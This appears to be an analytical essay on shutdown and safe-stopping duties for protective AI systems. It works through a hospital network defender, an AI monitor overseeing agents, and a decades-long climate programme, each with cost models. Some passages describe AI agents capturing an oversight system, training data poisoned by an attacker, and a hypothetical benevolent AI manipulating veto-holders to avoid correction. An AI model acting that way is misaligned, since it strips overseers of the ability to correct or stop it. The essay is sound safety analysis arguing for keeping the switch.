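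*Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) separates two causes of shared errors in tests of how well language models understand their teammates, including in the cooperative card game Hanabi. Copies of one model misread a teammate together far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Mixing different models removed the excess that came from using copies, but some teammates were hard for every model to read, which was enough to predict joint errors at 3.8 to 11.2 times the independent rate.

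Suppose an AI defender and its AI fallback each miss 5% of attacks. If they failed independently, 0.25% of attacks would get past both. With the multipliers from the card game Hanabi, between 0.95% and 2.8% would. Nobody has shown that network defence resembles Hanabi, so these figures only illustrate how much of a second model's benefit could be lost.

None of these studies tested a fallback in use, and a fallback usually has an easier job than the system it replaces. Two models that both misjudge a clever attack may both still be able to close a connection. Before relying on a pair of models, a hospital could test them together on simulated attacks, adapting a method from *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026). The paper samples each model's answers to difficult science questions several times and counts how often two models give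 the same wrong answer. It then compares this count with a baseline from the wrong answers of all the other models, which shows whether the pair shares more errors than the questions explain.

### Stopping part of the system, or stopping it slowly

The duty could also apply to a whole system instead of each component. For example, a hospital could protect its network with two AI defenders, much as the X-29 had two kinds of flight computer. Staff could switch off either defender at any moment, but would switch off both only after bringing the network to a state that fixed rules could manage.

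This works until the staff distrust both defenders, for example because an attacker tampered with the data used to train them. The hospital then needs a way to stop everything, even if stopping is slower or does more harm.

A partial stop can reduce the danger while keeping some of the protection. The staff could stop the AI from disconnecting computers, which could do serious damage if the AI were faulty, but let it keep blocking known attacks. This assumes that the fault is in the part they switched off. If an intruder controlled the whole system, it might let the intruder's attacks through.

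A delayed stop gives the system time to reach a recoverable state, but a faulty system keeps doing harm in the meantime. Let p be the chance that the system is faulty, h the harm a faulty one does per minute, and τ the length of the delay in minutes. If an abrupt stop would do J more harm than an orderly one, waiting is better only if

phτ < J.

A fixed delay is therefore a poor rule. People with strong evidence of a fault should be able to stop the system immediately, even though this will do more damage to whatever depends on it.

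### Network defence at machine speed

Suppose a hospital group has 10,000 connected computers and an AI defender that isolates any infected one within seconds. Without the AI, the number of infected computers doubles every two minutes. Staff need 20 minutes to take over and can restore up to 500 computers without disrupting urgent care.

If they stop the AI while a single computer is infected, ten doublings produce 1,024 infected computers before they are ready. In general, if n computers are infected at the moment of the stop and the fallback takes t minutes to act, the stop is safe only if

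n × 2^(t/2) ≤ 500.

| Fallback | Time to take over | Most infected computers at the moment of a safe stop |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who have other duties | 20 minutes | 0 |
| Staff on standby | 10 minutes | 15 |
| A program with fixed rules | 10 seconds | 471 |

If human staff are the only fallback, the constraint argument largely succeeds. The group could comply by dividing its network into sections of 400 computers with barriers between them, so that an infection in one section could never reach more computers than the staff can restore. But the barriers would slow doctors' access to records in other sections every day, even without an attack.

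The program with fixed rules avoids most of this loss. It could disconnect every computer that behaves unusually, including many healthy ones, but it would do so only during a stop. The hospital group would have to maintain the program and, as in a Simplex system, keep the switch that starts it outside the AI's control.

If attackers cut the doubling time to ten seconds, the program can recover from only 250 infected computers, and at one second it can't recover from any. The group would then need a faster program or the barriers after all.

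An AI can also use its ability in advance to build protection that works without it. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an AI software engineer that rewrites old programs and proves that the new versions have none of the bugs attackers exploit. These repairs would remain if the AI were switched off. If they lengthened the doubling time from two minutes to ten, the staff who need 20 minutes could recover from 125 infected computers instead of none.

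The AI would have to infer what each old program was supposed to do, and a proof based on a wrong inference would guarantee the wrong behaviour. The group would therefore have to check the specifications and introduce the new software gradually. The measure seems worth the trouble because it is the only one here that both improves protection while the AI is running and makes the AI easier to stop. The *Safeguarded AI* programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has moved in this direction and now concentrates on tools for mathematical assurance and on applying them to cybersecurity. Dalrymple led the programme before becoming its technical adviser.

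### An AI that monitors other AI agents

People cannot review everything that a thousand agents do, so another AI may have to watch them. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) describes a "gatekeeper" AI that would keep other agents within agreed limits, for example while they balance an electricity grid. Tomašev and colleagues propose automatic circuit breakers for markets where agents trade with one another. The mild responses would slow particular agents or make their transactions more expensive, and the most severe would pause all activity except essential work.

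When the monitor stops, the operators can let the agents keep running or halt them too. Suppose 1,000 agents together do work worth $5,000 an hour. Without monitoring, there is a 1% chance each hour that one of them causes $2 million of damage, so the expected damage is $20,000 an hour. The monitor prevents 90% of that damage. Halting every agent immediately leaves some tasks in a bad state, which costs $30,000. Giving the agents ten minutes to reach a safe point avoids this cost.

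| When the monitor stops | Expected cost of a 1-hour outage | Expected cost of a 4-hour outage |
|---|---|---|
| The agents run on | $20,000 | $80,000 |
| The agents halt at once | $35,000 | $50,000 |
| The agents halt within ten minutes, at a safe point | $7,500 | $22,500 |

Halting the agents at a safe point is much better than halting them at once or letting them run on. If the outage lasts less than two hours, letting them run on is better than halting them at once. This assumes the monitor stopped for a reason unrelated to the agents, such as a power cut. If it stopped while checking something suspicious, the danger during those ten minutes may be far greater. Once the chance of serious damage exceeds about 9% an hour, an immediate halt is the best choice. The operators should therefore halt the agents at once unless they have good reason to think the outage is harmless.

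Some agents may be too important to halt, such as one that runs a hospital's network defence. If 20 of the 1,000 keep working, the expected damage is only $400 an hour, and a few people might be able to watch that many. But companies have an incentive to call their own agents essential, so someone else should draw up the list of essential agents before an outage.

A halt also has to reach any work the agents have passed on, so Tomašev and colleagues want the system to track every process an agent has started or delegated.

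The monitor does not need an exemption, even if it is far better than people at recognising dangerous behaviour. Its protection matters only while the agents are active, and the operators can stop them too. In the example, stopping safely requires regular safe points in the agents' tasks and a separate control that can halt them. The main drawback is the lost work. People also need to be able to stop the monitor because, as Tomašev and colleagues warn, powerful people or a group of AI agents might capture the oversight system. Whoever controlled it could halt competitors' agents or let harmful ones continue.

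### A climate programme that runs for decades

The most ambitious example from Dalrymple and colleagues is an AI that devises geoengineering to stabilise the climate without damaging ecosystems. Such an AI might direct aircraft that spread reflective particles high in the atmosphere. The particles fall out within two years, so the warming they held back returns soon after the flights stop.

The people and ecosystems below could adapt if the warming returned gradually. Let M be the warming that the programme holds back, r the fastest tolerable return in degrees per decade, and L the number of decades for which a fallback could keep the flights going while reducing them. A stop is safe only if

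M ≤ rL.

If r is 0.1 °C per decade and the fallback could last three decades, the programme may hold back at most 0.3 °C of warming. If the AI could otherwise hold back 1 °C, the duty would reduce the cooling by 0.7 °C, a large part of the benefit. To avoid that loss, governments would need a fallback that could last a century.

The fallback, however, would not need superhuman ability. People could follow a prepared timetable using ordinary pilots and aircraft. Without the AI they would probably distribute the particles less well, and some regions might get too little rain. But the main difficulty is keeping the crews, factories and funding in place through wars and changes of government. Even an AI that could run the programme perfectly would depend on the same aircraft and money, so it would need most of this preparation anyway.

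Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving an AI for a limited period, after which it shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. For the climate programme, the safe mode would be the timetable for phasing out the flights.

In *A list of core AI safety problems*, Dalrymple adds limits on what the AI tries to achieve. One caps its target at, for example, a 98% chance of success, because an AI that keeps trying to raise the chance can always do so by gaining more power. Another penalises the AI for making the world differ from how it would have been if no powerful AI had acted. The climate programme's designers would have to exempt the intended cooling from this penalty, and after thirty years they would struggle to say what the world would have been like without the programme. The limits are much easier to apply to a short task, such as designing the timetable,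 than to running the programme.

A commenter on the list doubted that anyone could verify such plans, because a realistic model of the world has too many possible states. Dalrymple agreed that existing methods would not scale well and expected to need AI to help find the proofs. If the AI found no adequate proof, nobody would carry out the plan. This is a safe way for an experiment to fail, but people who were counting on the programme for protection would go without that protection.

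### A protector nobody can correct

If a protective system beyond human ability had the wrong goals and could not be stopped, it would pursue them more effectively than a weaker system would, and nobody could correct them. That risk counts against treating all these costs as reasons to make the most important protective systems impossible to stop, even though operators could then never stop them by mistake and attackers could not use the off switch.

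Worldwide programmes are especially vulnerable to errors in a system's idea of safety because people may discover them only after many years. Clark mentions Ben Goertzel's idea of an "AI Nanny" with surveillance and policing powers to keep humanity safe from itself. If such a system misunderstood safety, it might still look successful at first, because crime and accidents could fall while it gradually banned a growing number of harmless activities.

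Correct goals don't fully solve the problem. Clark's argument that a benevolent system might manipulate the few people who hold a veto becomes stronger as the population grows. Suppose 1,000 people can veto a programme that protects eight billion, and the system weighs everyone's welfare equally and adds it up. Even if manipulation ruined the lives of those 1,000 people, the total would fall by only one part in eight million. The system would gain by manipulating them if this improved its results by more than that. Giving a million people a veto would raise the loss to only one part in 8,000.

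Clark thinks the strongest remedy is a system that expects correction to improve its work, because that benefit does not shrink as the population grows. A good fallback also helps, since people can hardly use their veto against a system they can no longer do without.

Mistaken and malicious stops are a real danger, but there are less drastic ways to prevent them than removing the switch. For instance, ending the climate programme could require approval from three of five independent institutions. That would be far too slow for the hospital network, where an attack can spread in minutes, but the climate programme can wait a few days.

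### Who would exempt what?

People who want humans to keep the ability to shut down AI systems have different reasons. Stuart Russell co-wrote *The Off-Switch Game*, in which a robot leaves its off switch alone because it is unsure what people want. He also co-wrote the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues, which recommends AI hardware with a time limit or a remote kill switch as an early practical step. That proposal requires a backup where shutting down would be dangerous, so Russell's position is that systems should both comply with shutdown and stop safely. He has also warned of "enfeeblement", in which people come to depend on machines to make their decisions.

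Anthropic's 2026 constitution, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, relies less on the model's uncertainty. It asks Claude not to undermine legitimate human efforts to correct it or shut it down, even when Claude is confident in its own judgement, though Claude may object openly. Anthropic accepts that this could sometimes prevent a good action, but thinks people cannot yet verify an AI's values well enough to risk letting it resist. It expects to give Claude more independence as trust grows. The constitution mainly concerns compliance, so it does not settle what condition things should be left in after a stop.

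Tomašev and colleagues would let some automated overseers stop agents, because the overseers could "react at superhuman speeds". This power does not make the overseers themselves immune from interruption. The plan also gives several independent bodies of trained people authority to intervene.

Dalrymple would let the underlying AI system become very powerful, but favours "containing that power and limiting its use". People would use it only to get plans for bounded tasks, such as supplying clean water, and those plans would have to meet agreed safety requirements for a limited time.

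Critics such as Thorstad object that some designs for accepting shutdown give up too much performance. Supporters of safety measures also worry about lost performance and added expense, because these affect whether anyone adopts the measures. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a high safety tax encourages developers to skimp on safety. Tomašev and colleagues point out that if safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive, customers may choose a less safe competitor. They suggest safety certificates that would let safer agents charge more. A duty on all suppliers would address this problem more directly, as long as customers could not buy from a country without the duty.

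### When an exemption could be defended

An exemption could release a system from the duty to stop safely or from the duty to stop at all. The first is milder. It would let the system enter a state where stopping it would do serious harm, but people could still stop it if continuing looked even worse. The second would remove the off switch and take that choice away, so it needs a much stronger justification.

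| Condition for an exemption from safe stopping | Evidence it would need |
|---|---|
| No available fallback can prevent the harm | Drills or realistic simulations with every plausible fallback |
| The dangerous period has a definite end | Measurements of how long it lasts, including under bad conditions |
| The operator did not create the need by neglecting the fallback | Maintenance and test records from before people relied on the system |
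| People can correct or replace the system while it runs | Successful handovers to a different system during normal operation |
| Stops are rare enough for the benefit to exceed the risk | Records of faults, crashes and deliberate stops, checked by outsiders |

The last condition is probably the hardest to meet. In the earlier example, an exemption made sense only if the chance of a stop was below 0.4% a year. To show this with 95% confidence, a supplier would need about 750 years of operation without a stop. If 750 hospitals used the system, the supplier could collect those years of operation in one year.

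But those hospitals would all be running the same model, so one hidden fault could affect all of them on the same day. A year without incidents at 750 hospitals might therefore be little better evidence of safety than a year without incidents at one. The supplier would need evidence from varied conditions and from deliberate attempts to make the system fail. Even then, it could not easily rule out a fault that appears only in a situation nobody has tested.

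Removing the switch would also require evidence that people's attempts to stop the system do more harm than good. Suppose a mistaken stop loses 1,000 patient-hours, while leaving a faulty system running loses 100,000. Locking the switch is then better only if fewer than about one attempt in 100 is justified. Past records could not establish this for a fault that has never occurred, and people would need the switch most during such a fault. If mistaken stops were common, the operator could restrict who may use the switch instead of removing it.

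The hospital group could reasonably ask for a few minutes' exemption from safe stopping while its AI contains an outbreak that no fallback could handle. Its staff could still switch the AI off at any time. The monitor needs no exemption because its operators can halt the agents. The climate programme should not start with an exemption, because its builders have years to prepare a fallback before anyone depends on the programme, and they can counteract less warming until it is ready.
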